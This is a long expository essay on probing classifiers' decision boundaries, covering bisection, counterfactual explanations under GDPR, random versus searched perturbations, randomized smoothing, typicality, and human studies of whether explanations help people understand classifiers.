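Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £20,000 and approves an otherwise identical person who earns £60,000. The investigator submits the same application with £40,000. If the lender refuses, the decision changes somewhere between £40,000 and £60,000; if it approves, somewhere between £20,000 and £40,000. Each query halves the range and leaves a refused income at one end and an approved one at the other. Twelve queries narrow the range to less than £10.

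When the features are yes/no answers, which have no midpoint, an investigator can bisect a sequence of single changes. The refused applicant from the first example had a steady job, no missed payments and a phone contract, but no savings, home or long-standing address. An approved applicant with all five of the things that count and no phone contract differs from the refused one in four answers. Starting from the refused applicant, the investigator plans to change these in the order phone, savings, address, home. The lender approves after two changes and refuses after one, so adding savings changed the decision. The investigator then puts the phone contract back in a third query, which confirms that adding savings alone is enough. A different order could have identified the address or the home instead, since either would also have been enough.

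Bisection finds one crossing even if the label changes several times along the path. That crossing may be far from the nearest point of the boundary, so the distance to it is an upper limit on the true distance. For example, a lender might approve anyone whose income and savings add up to at least £50,000. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000, the path to someone with £50,000 and £10,000 crosses the boundary after £10,000. The path to someone with £45,000 and £25,000 crosses it after about £7,070, measured in a straight line.

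*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) tightens that limit by bisecting the path from the case to each of the nearest training examples of the opposite class and keeping the closest crossing. Ten paths with twenty halvings each take 200 queries, however many fields the form has. But the investigator needs the training data, and a nearer crossing may lie in a direction where there are no examples.

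They then fit a linear surrogate model around the crossing, whereas LIME fits one around the case itself. Their reason is that the decision affects people more directly than the score does. Someone refused a mortgage may not care whether a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably cares what would have changed the bank's decision.

For images, Vlassopoulos and colleagues train a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then bisect and measure distance between these lists. They don't measure distance in pixels because moving an object slightly changes many pixel values but hardly changes what a person sees. With this method they found that blur and open mouths improperly affected a classifier of celebrity photographs. The distances depend on the second network as well as the classifier, so two investigators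 who compress the images differently may disagree about which change is smallest.

### Blending medical images

Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from NHS England, tried a similar test on medical scans in *MedISure*. Using only the classifier's labels, they laid one image over another in varying proportions and recorded the proportion at which the label changed.

Their brain-tumour test set had 17 scans without a tumour and 21 with one, which makes 357 pairs with one scan of each kind. They made 60 blends of each pair, 21,420 in all. Halving the interval between the two scans six times would have located a change in label about as precisely with a tenth of the queries, but evenly spaced blends also show whether the label changes more than once and where along the path the errors fall.

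For a network that was 97% accurate, the label usually changed slightly below the halfway point. For one that was 71% accurate, it changed at about 0.3 on average. Byfield and colleagues interpret the first result as a tendency to report tumours that aren't there, and the second as a bias towards "no tumour". These interpretations contradict each other, because both shifts are in the same direction. Byfield and colleagues describe the low end of the scale as mostly tumour-free. If that is correct, the weaker network is biased towards "tumour", because on average it switches to that label when the tumour scan makes up only about 30% of the blend.

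They also assume that the halfway point is the safest place for the boundary. This is doubtful, because two superimposed images match no real patient, and a radiologist might still see a tumour plainly at 30% strength. The test is more convincing as a way of finding fragile decisions. In a three-class breast-cancer classifier, some images wrongly labelled "normal" changed label when only a small amount of another class was blended in. Byfield and colleagues say that only their method gives this kind of insight without confidence scores, but the bisection of 2020 also located the boundary from labels alone.

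### Searching for the smallest change

With access to scores, an investigator can do without a second example and let an optimiser look for the change. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, start from a case $x_0$ and look for an altered case $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{mix}}(x, x_0) + \lambda_2 \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

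The first term stays above zero until the classifier ranks the desired class highest. The second penalises changing features together, more heavily when they are unrelated. The third penalises the size of the change, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. At the end, the program cancels any change too small to matter.

The second term makes a large difference. Here is the average number of features that three versions of the search changed in order to correct a misclassified case:

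| Data (number of features) | Penalty on size only | Penalty on size and number of changes | Penalty on size and unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30) | 28.2 | 16.7 | 7.5 |
| Handwritten digits (64) | 55.3 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| Wine quality (11) | 10.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Insurance customers (85) | 80.7 | 31.6 | 13.8 |

A search that minimises only straight-line distance changes nearly every feature a little, because the shortest path to a slanting boundary has a component along almost all of them. The search finds the correct distance, but its result is useless to a person who wants to know what to change. As with sorting cases, "smallest" needs a stated measure.

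In one example, a classifier gave an insurance customer a 43% chance of buying a policy. Changing three features (relationship status, a brand-related insurance attribute and the contribution to a trailer policy) raised this to 50%, while a rival method needed eight changes. Three changes are easier to read, but hardly anyone would change their relationship status to alter an insurance model's prediction, and the insurer learns mainly that the prediction depends on relationship status.

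Using the method requires knowing how the classifier's class probabilities change when each feature changes slightly, so labels alone aren't enough. For classifiers that don't provide this information, such as decision trees, Kuriabov and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the classifier, search on the imitation, and check each result on the original.

Searching through an imitation complicates their comparison of four digit classifiers. For 100 images, they counted how many of the nine wrong digits each classifier could be made to report within a given limit on how much the image could change. At the smallest limit, the average was 2.8 for a convolutional network and 0.06 for a random forest. At the largest, it was all 9 for the network and 0.27 for the forest. The network was the most accurate of the four on unaltered images, and they conclude that it is clearly the least robust.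 But they searched the network directly and the forest through its imitation. A successful search proves that the boundary is at least that close, but a poor search can fail even when the boundary is near, so the forest may be less robust than it looks.

### The smallest change as an explanation

"With savings, you would have been approved" is a *counterfactual explanation*, a description of a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in a 2017 paper on automated decisions and European data protection law. The explanations were appealing partly because they don't require anyone to examine the model's internal workings.

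The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 (case C-203/22) came close to this idea in its remark about variations in the customer's data. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court described such variations as one suitable way to provide this information, but did not require a counterfactual in every case. It also held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A counterfactual should raise fewer trade-secret problems than most explanations because it gives a result without disclosing the rule.

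It also leaves out alternatives. The refused applicant could have gained approval through savings, a home or a long-standing address, each of which is a single change. A lender that mentions only savings is telling the truth, but it can choose which of the three equally short routes to disclose. An applicant can act on only some of these routes, since no one can build up a ten-year address history by next month.

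The statement also holds only if the other answers stay the same. If an applicant builds up savings by skipping a loan payment, one answer changes to yes but another changes to no, and the lender will refuse again.

Kuriabov and colleagues point out that if a label changes when a feature is altered by less than the instrument's precision, the decision is unstable and someone should measure that feature more carefully. For a patient near such a boundary, repeating a blood test may be more useful than explaining the first result.

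### Why random changes miss a nearby boundary

Random perturbation can fail badly at detecting a nearby boundary when an input has many features, though it seems simpler because it needs no search. If a loan form has 1,000 yes/no fields and the lender looks at only one, every applicant is a single change away from the other decision, but changing a field at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the right one. After 300 tries, there is still a 74% chance that the investigator has never seen the decision change.

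For numerical features, the effect is easiest to calculate when the boundary is flat. Let $r$ be the distance from the case to the boundary, and let $w$ be a direction of length 1 that points straight at it. The investigator adds independent, normally distributed noise $\delta$ to each of $d$ values, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect on the label, so only the part of the noise along $w$ counts:

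$$w \cdot \delta = w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$$

This sum is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2(w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2)$. The squares add up to 1, because $w$ has length 1, so the standard deviation is just $\sigma$. The label changes when the sum exceeds $r$:

$$\Pr(\text{label changes}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The whole noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which grows with the number of features $d$.

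A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the boundary is at distance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the noise vector is about 97 units long. But the noise changes the label only if its component toward the boundary exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about once in 31,600 trials. An investigator who ran 1,000 trials would have a 97% chance of seeing no change and calling the image central.

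The shortest change to this image could be invisible. Spread evenly, it alters each value by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two-thirds of a brightness step in an ordinary digital picture. The random noise alters each value about a hundred times as much, but its contributions mostly cancel out, while the shortest change's contributions all add up.

### Random directions and curved boundaries

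Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study how far one must move a case in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat, moving one unit in a random direction typically brings the case only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ units closer to it, so the distance to the boundary in that direction is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance, or about 388 times for the image above.

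They also consider a mixture of chance and search, in which the investigator picks $m$ random directions and then finds the shortest label-changing combination of them. The distance falls to about

$$\sqrt{d/m} \times r$$

When the number of directions searched is 1% of the number of features, the distance found to the boundary is only ten times the shortest distance. A small search therefore corrects most of the overestimate of robustness that comes from testing with random noise.

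The formula extends to curved boundaries if they don't curve too much. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature $\kappa$ by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary on either side, at the point where the ball has to be smallest. The curvature is 1 divided by that ball's radius, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. The result then holds, up to constant factors and with a stated probability, when

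$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and the desired confidence. This is a strict condition. For a single random direction in the 150,528-value image, the ball's radius must be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. For 1% of the dimensions, a radius of about 500 times the distance can be enough.

Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure the curvature of real networks in full, but flat slices through the boundaries of three classifiers looked nearly straight except where several classes met. They also tested the formula on four image networks, with $m$ as small as 1% of $d$. On average, the measured distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. This is strong support for the mixed search but weaker support for a single random direction, a case their averages don't cover and where the condition is hardest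 to meet.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, fix the greatest length of the noise instead of its size per value. If an investigator draws random changes evenly from a ball of radius $\rho$ around a case, and a flat boundary lies at distance $r$, they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{label changes}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

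The bracket is less than 1, so the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, the chance is at most about one in ten million.

They then tried trained networks. For each image, they looked for a small label-changing alteration in one well-chosen direction. Where they found one, they made 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times its length:

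| Images | Values per image | Small change found | Label changed at least once: up to 2× | up to 5× | up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
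| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The last three columns cover only the images with a known small change that flips the label. Almost all of these images kept their label through all 2,000 trials of random changes twice as long as the known one. For ImageNet, whose images are much larger, nearly all kept their label even when the random changes were ten times as long as the known one. A case can therefore be central by its flip rate and still lie very close to the boundary.

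The figures for smaller images don't fit the flat-boundary formula. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, at most about 0.02% of images should change label in 2,000 trials under the formula, but 40.6% did. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the true distances are shorter than those Sutton and colleagues found. The second is quite likely, as they tried only one direction per image. If the true distance were half the measured one, even a flat boundary would produce a change in about 0.3% of trials, and almost every run of 2,000 would include one.

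They also show that random noise does work in a model where two classes meet with no gap between them. The chance of a label change does not vanish as features are added, because most cases lie so close to the boundary that even the small part of the noise pointing towards it can carry them across. A gap between typical cases and the boundary is normally a good property in a classifier, but it makes the boundary hard to find with random tests.

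### Looking in the right directions

Pictures of the boundary can mislead in the same way. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a slice through a network's input space along random directions usually shows the boundary far from the case, while other slices through the same case show it close by.

The boundary is close in the directions that the classifier uses, so measuring the distance one direction at a time is another way of finding key features. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, of which only one carried information about the class. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 27.9 when they looked for the shortest change within three random dimensions,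 and 102 when they also excluded the informative direction.

They applied this to photographs by separating broad patterns from fine detail. For networks trained on ImageNet, the boundary was close for changes to broad patterns and far for changes to fine detail. They then swapped the two in the training images, putting the information from the broad patterns into the fine detail, and the distances largely swapped too. This is good evidence that the distances depend mainly on which features were useful in the training data, not on the network's design.

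To measure the distance to the boundary, an investigator should therefore search along features the classifier is known or suspected to use. The distance found is still only an upper limit, because no finite search can rule out a shorter change in an untried direction.

### Turning a vote into a guarantee

Random noise can provide a lower limit as well, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They build a *smoothed classifier* that adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, submits each noisy copy to the original classifier, and returns the label that wins the vote. If the winning label's true share of the vote is at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance of

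$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With noise of 0.25 per value and a share of 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guarantee works because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all possible boundary shapes, a flat boundary perpendicular to the move reduces the winning label's share the most. Even then, its share is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance 1, the winning share is $\Phi(4)$ and the formula gives a radius of exactly 1.

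The investigator has to estimate $p$ from a sample, and large radii require large samples. By the rule for runs without a flip, if 1,000 votes are unanimous, the share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69. A radius of 1 takes about 100,000 unanimous votes.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. This is true if the noise is about as long as the distance being measured. Smoothing uses much longer noise (97 units for a radius of about 1 in the example), and the number of samples it needs depends on the ratio of the radius to $\sigma$, not on the number of features. However, the original classifier must still recognise images with that much noise added. One remedy is to train it on noisy images, but when Sutton and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, accuracy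 fell substantially and small changes still misled the networks about as easily as before.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. The original classifier could assign a different class to a small region right next to the case, and if few noisy copies land there, they will barely affect the vote. An outside investigator with query access can calculate the radius for a lender's classifier, but the guarantee applies to the lender's decisions only if the lender makes them by such a vote.

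## How central cases differ from typical, confident and correct ones

A central case is one whose label survives every perturbation tried. A case can be central even if it isn't a good example of its class, the classifier isn't confident about it, and its label is wrong and most people would disagree with it.

### Blackbirds and penguins

Dix's online glossary gives a blackbird as an example of a central bird and a penguin as a boundary one. Psychologists call this *typicality*. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people consistently rate some members of a category as better examples than others. Her American subjects rated robins among the best examples of birds and penguins among the worst, although they knew that penguins are birds.

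Typicality depends on how close a case is to most of its own class, while centrality depends on how far it is from the other classes. A penguin is an atypical bird because it differs from most others, but that doesn't make it easy to mistake for something else.

Typical and central cases can differ widely, as the loan form shows. In the population where 80% of applicants answer yes to each question, the lender refuses 5.8% of them. Of those refused, 88% have two yeses, so the typical refused applicant is one changed answer away from approval and is a boundary case. By the earlier limits, a refusal is central only if the applicant has no yeses, which is true of one refused applicant in 181.

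For trained networks the two properties do tend to go together. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five measures of how well an example represents a dataset:

- **Distance:** the distance to the decision boundary, as found by an optimiser.
- **Retraining:** how little the network's output for the example changes after further training on other data.
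- **Agreement:** how closely a group of different networks agree about the example.
- **Confidence:** the average top score from such a group.
- **Privacy:** how far training can mask the influence of individual examples, using a technique called differential privacy, before networks stop classifying this one correctly.

Carlini and colleagues tested all five measures on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, and found strong correlations overall. Agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, which is unsurprising since they measure nearly the same thing. On the three smaller datasets, distance also correlated very strongly with retraining. They think this is because both measure closeness to the decision boundary, distance by moving the example and retraining by moving the boundary.

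They also asked 400 people to pick either the best or the worst example from grids of nine random pictures of one class. For digits, 25% of the choices for worst came from the tenth of examples with the shortest distances. Random choice would have given 10%. If people had always agreed with the measure, the figure would have been 61%, because the other 39% of grids contain no picture from that tenth. So distance partly reflects what people see as a bad example.

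The evidence is less clear on whether the most central cases are the ones people find most typical. When 50 people saw the same grids, 80% agreed on the worst picture but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choice. Perhaps several of the nine pictures in a grid usually looked equally good.

Carlini and colleagues searched the MNIST training set for digits that scored badly on the privacy measure but well on the others, and found every 1 with serifs. Few people write a 1 that way, so training that masks the influence of individual examples hides the pattern, but ordinary networks learn it reliably. Like penguins among birds, these digits are unusual members of their class that a classifier can still handle well.

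### High scores

On average, networks classify handwritten 1s with extremely high confidence, yet the 1s lie close to the decision boundary. This closeness may be partly because a small extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7.

Confidence here means the percentage that a network assigns to its chosen class. With two classes, the usual formula depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

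The loan applicant with three yeses scores 3 for approval and 2 for refusal, which gives a confidence of 73%. If the lender multiplied every score by ten, it would make the same decisions, but its confidence in approving this applicant would rise to 99.995%. If it divided every score by ten, its confidence in approving even an applicant with five yeses would be only 62%. With either change, the applicant with three yeses is still one change from refusal, and the applicant with five is still three changes away.

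For numerical features, the distance to the boundary also depends on how quickly the gap closes as the input changes:

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\text{fastest rate at which the gap closes}}$$

Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator of this fraction by ten, so the distance stays the same, whereas confidence depends only on the numerator. In the chest X-ray experiment, swapping a single marker changed the prediction from a near-certain negative to an even chance.

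A network can also be confident about an image that shows nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps any alteration that raises the score for some class. The algorithm needs only the scores, so it would work on an opaque classifier. For a network trained on digits, fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images for each of the ten digits, which the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

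The ImageNet network was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it built images from regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Many of the patterned images included a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network to put fooling images in a separate class, but the algorithm kept finding new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

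The ImageNet network was a version of AlexNet, a design from 2012. Its top prediction was wrong on 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment didn't measure how easily the labels of the evolved images would change. Some of these images could be central cases, which would mean a case can be both confident and central without belonging to any class.

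Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started from real photographs and took nearly everything away. For each CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 out of 1,024. They compared this with keeping a random 5%. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly:

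| Network | Whole image | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on whole images, but four people classifying 100 images reduced to those pixels averaged only 19.2% accuracy. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, the part it needed was mostly the outline of the plate and the table behind it.

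A label can survive the loss of 95% of an image without being extremely stable, as the last column shows. Carter and colleagues searched for a very large change that keeps the label, not for the smallest change that alters it. Finding one such large change doesn't show that others of the same size would also keep the label.

They argue that the selected pixels contain real regularities of the dataset, because new networks trained only on these pixels did almost as well as networks trained on whole images. But the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their positions may reveal that prediction, which weakens this evidence. New networks trained on a random 5% of pixels avoid this problem and still classified 50% to 54% of images correctly.

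One partial remedy was to blank out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use. ResNet18 then needed more of an image to reach a given confidence. Its accuracy fell by one percentage point on ordinary images but rose from 75% to 80% on images with blur, noise and similar damage.

### Labels that should have changed

Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones to reach the same confidence. Some wrong labels are completely stable, such as the "dog" label on the earlier cat.

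A classifier makes a less obvious error when it keeps a correct label after a change that should alter it. Suppose a loan applicant with five yeses loses their job and starts missing payments. An experienced loan officer would probably refuse them now, but the classifier still counts three yeses and approves. The original applicant is a central case under the earlier limits partly because the classifier fails to respond to this change.

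Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the error with the help of an *oracle*, a source of right answers such as a human judge. If $D$ is the classifier and $o$ the oracle, the classifier is too insensitive when a change from $x$ to $x^*$ gives

$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

They produced such changes for whole images:

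1. They trained a network that can run backwards, recovering the input exactly from the numbers in its last layer. Some of those numbers are the class scores, and the others play no part in the classification.
2. They combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image.
3. They ran the network backwards to turn this combination into a new image.

The new image looks like the second one but gets exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's accuracy was ordinary, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A search on a standard ResNet, which can't run backwards, found images with approximately matching scores, so the problem isn't limited to reversible networks.

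The simplest example does not involve human judgement. The inputs lie on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The network learned to do this with 100% accuracy, but any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one along a path where the network's label for it never changed.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective. Once a few features are enough to predict the labels, training does not reward using the rest, so the network can ignore changes to them. Their experiments show that such inputs exist, but not how often they would turn up by accident. Constructing them also required access to the networks' internals. An outsider could run a cruder version of the test by making edits that people agree change the class and checking whether the classifier's label changes too.

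Training a classifier to be more stable can make it more likely to keep its label when the label should change. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that networks trained to keep their labels under all changes up to a fixed size were more prone to this error than ordinary networks. On the loan form, if one missed payment is a good reason to refuse someone, a lender that trains its classifier to ignore any single change also trains it to ignore that one. More applicants would then be central cases, but more decisions would be wrong.

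### Hart's park

The word "penumbra" already had a well-known use in legal philosophy. In a 1958 essay, H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, which belongs to the settled core of what "vehicle" means. Hart placed bicycles, roller skates and toy cars in a penumbra of debatable cases, where the word alone doesn't determine the answer and a judge has to rely on something else. Lon Fuller replied the same year that even the core depends on the rule's purpose, and gave the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial.

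Hart's penumbra is about how people apply a word, whereas a classifier's penumbra is about what happens to its label when the input changes. Two people can know everything about a bicycle and still disagree about whether it is a vehicle. If a classifier labels a photograph of a bicycle "vehicle" and keeps that label however an investigator alters the picture, the photograph is a central case for the classifier but a debatable one for Hart. A car photographed from directly above may be a boundary case for a classifier even though nobody doubts that a car is a vehicle.

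The zones don't correspond exactly either. Hart's penumbra includes the most doubtful cases of all, which would be boundary cases in Dix's kitbag.

### When people disagree about a picture

People and classifiers could still be uncertain about the same images, and researchers can test this on images that many people have labelled. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, to create the CIFAR-10H dataset. They found that ordinary networks don't reproduce how people's answers divide. Training on the proportions of human votes, instead of a single label per image, brought the networks' output closer to the human answers and made the networks more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes. This suggests some connection between human uncertainty and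 the position of the boundary, though it doesn't show that people and networks are uncertain about the same images.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, made the comparison image by image. They trained eight networks and recorded whether all eight gave an image the same label and whether all its human judges did. They used CIFAR-10H and a set of 3,572 photographs of faces, for which up to ten people had each chosen one of eight expressions:

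| | CIFAR-10H photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, networks unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People divided, networks divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They treat the third row as the dangerous one, because a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person would never refer these images. Confidence was also a poor guide to human disagreement. The absolute rank correlation between the two was 0.24 to 0.35 for the CIFAR-10H photographs, depending on the network, and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces.

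An image counts as divided if even one person dissents, so the 50.4% is less alarming than it looks. If 51 people each had a 2% chance of clicking the wrong label by accident, 64% of images would have at least one dissenting vote, which matches the actual figure. Accidents can't explain all the dissent, since dissenters tended to confuse similar animals, such as deer and horses. But most of the division is slight. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of the same images have a label uncertainty score below 0.1. Only eight of the 5,044 images in the third row got the wrong label from most of the networks.

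The faces are much better evidence. With ten judges, the same 2% slip rate would produce disagreement on only 18% of the pictures, but the judges disagreed on 72%. The doubt is also closer to Hart's, because two people can see a face well enough and still disagree about whether to call its expression "contempt". CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may be unable to see what is in them.

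Singh and Pakrashi's conclusion that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity seems too strong for the faces. The networks disagreed on 54% of the faces that people disagreed on and 19% of the faces that people agreed on, so their disagreement is a useful warning, though it misses nearly half of the contested faces. The face networks may have done better than the CIFAR-10 networks because they were trained on majority votes rather than a single given label per image, or because the type of doubt was different. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

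Singh and Pakrashi's evidence about central cases is also indirect, because they changed the network and kept the image the same. In the 2019 comparison of five measures, agreement between networks was correlated with distance to the boundary, so disagreement between networks is a plausible but imperfect proxy for instability. A direct test would perturb each face and compare its flip rate with the human vote.

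### The possible combinations

The table gives a case of each mismatch between centrality and the four other properties. The handwritten 1 comes from an experiment, and the rest are invented:

| Property | Central but lacks the property | Has the property but isn't central |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A refused applicant with no yeses | A refused applicant with two yeses |
| Confident | An applicant with five yeses whose lender divides its scores by ten | A handwritten 1 |
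| Correct | A cat that a classifier labels "dog" under every perturbation | A reliable borrower whom the lender approves with exactly three yeses |
| Agreed by people | A bicycle that a classifier labels "vehicle" under every perturbation | A car photographed from above |

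## Whether key features and sorted cases help people understand a classifier

Correctly ranking a classifier's features and sorting its cases does not necessarily help anyone understand the classifier better. Dix claimed that sorted cases would help people grasp the classes and that they could be used to train a second, more readable classifier. Other researchers have tested claims similar to both of these.

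### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues showed their husky-or-wolf classifier, which relied on snow, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. It labelled eight correctly, but labelled one husky on snow "wolf" and one wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that mattered, and answered again.

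| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow from the ten answers alone. Only two students failed to name the snow at the end, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had named it.

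Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people with no training in machine learning to repair the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Each person read ten explained messages and marked the words that a classifier of religious views shouldn't use. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the religious and atheist websites. Messages chosen to cover many important words without repetition led to better classifiers than messages chosen at random. BB3 doesn't choose its central cases this way, so they could all illustrate the same few features.

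### Predicting the classifier's answer

Spotting one bad feature is easier than knowing what a classifier will do next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured the second ability, which researchers call *simulatability*. They used one network that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions of what the networks would answer, with one of five kinds of explanation:

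- **LIME:** five features with their weights.
- **Anchor:** a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the label will very probably stay the same if the rest of the input varies.
- **Prototype:** the most similar of a set of examples that the network has learned to compare inputs with.
- **Path to the boundary:** a series of edits that leads from the case to one with the other label.
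- **Composite:** a combination of all four.

In one test, students studied 16 cases with the network's answers, predicted its answers to new cases, studied the same 16 cases with explanations, and then predicted again. In the other test, they saw a case and its label and predicted the label of a perturbed version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. Half the network's answers in the tests were wrong, so a student couldn't do well by giving the true answer each time.

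Before the explanations, students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The table gives the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% margins. The last two columns split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New cases | Perturbed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
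| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Path to the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty results, LIME on income and prototypes on perturbed cases, are clearly above zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty, so even these two are weak evidence. The study therefore gives little support to the explanations, but it doesn't show that they fail. The margins of error are so wide that a gain of ten points from seeing the path to the boundary is still possible.

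Two rows of the table come close to Dix's idea. The path ends in a boundary case, and the prototypes resemble central cases, although nobody tested how stable their labels were. The prototype method also needs a specially built network, so an outsider can't apply it to a lender's classifier.

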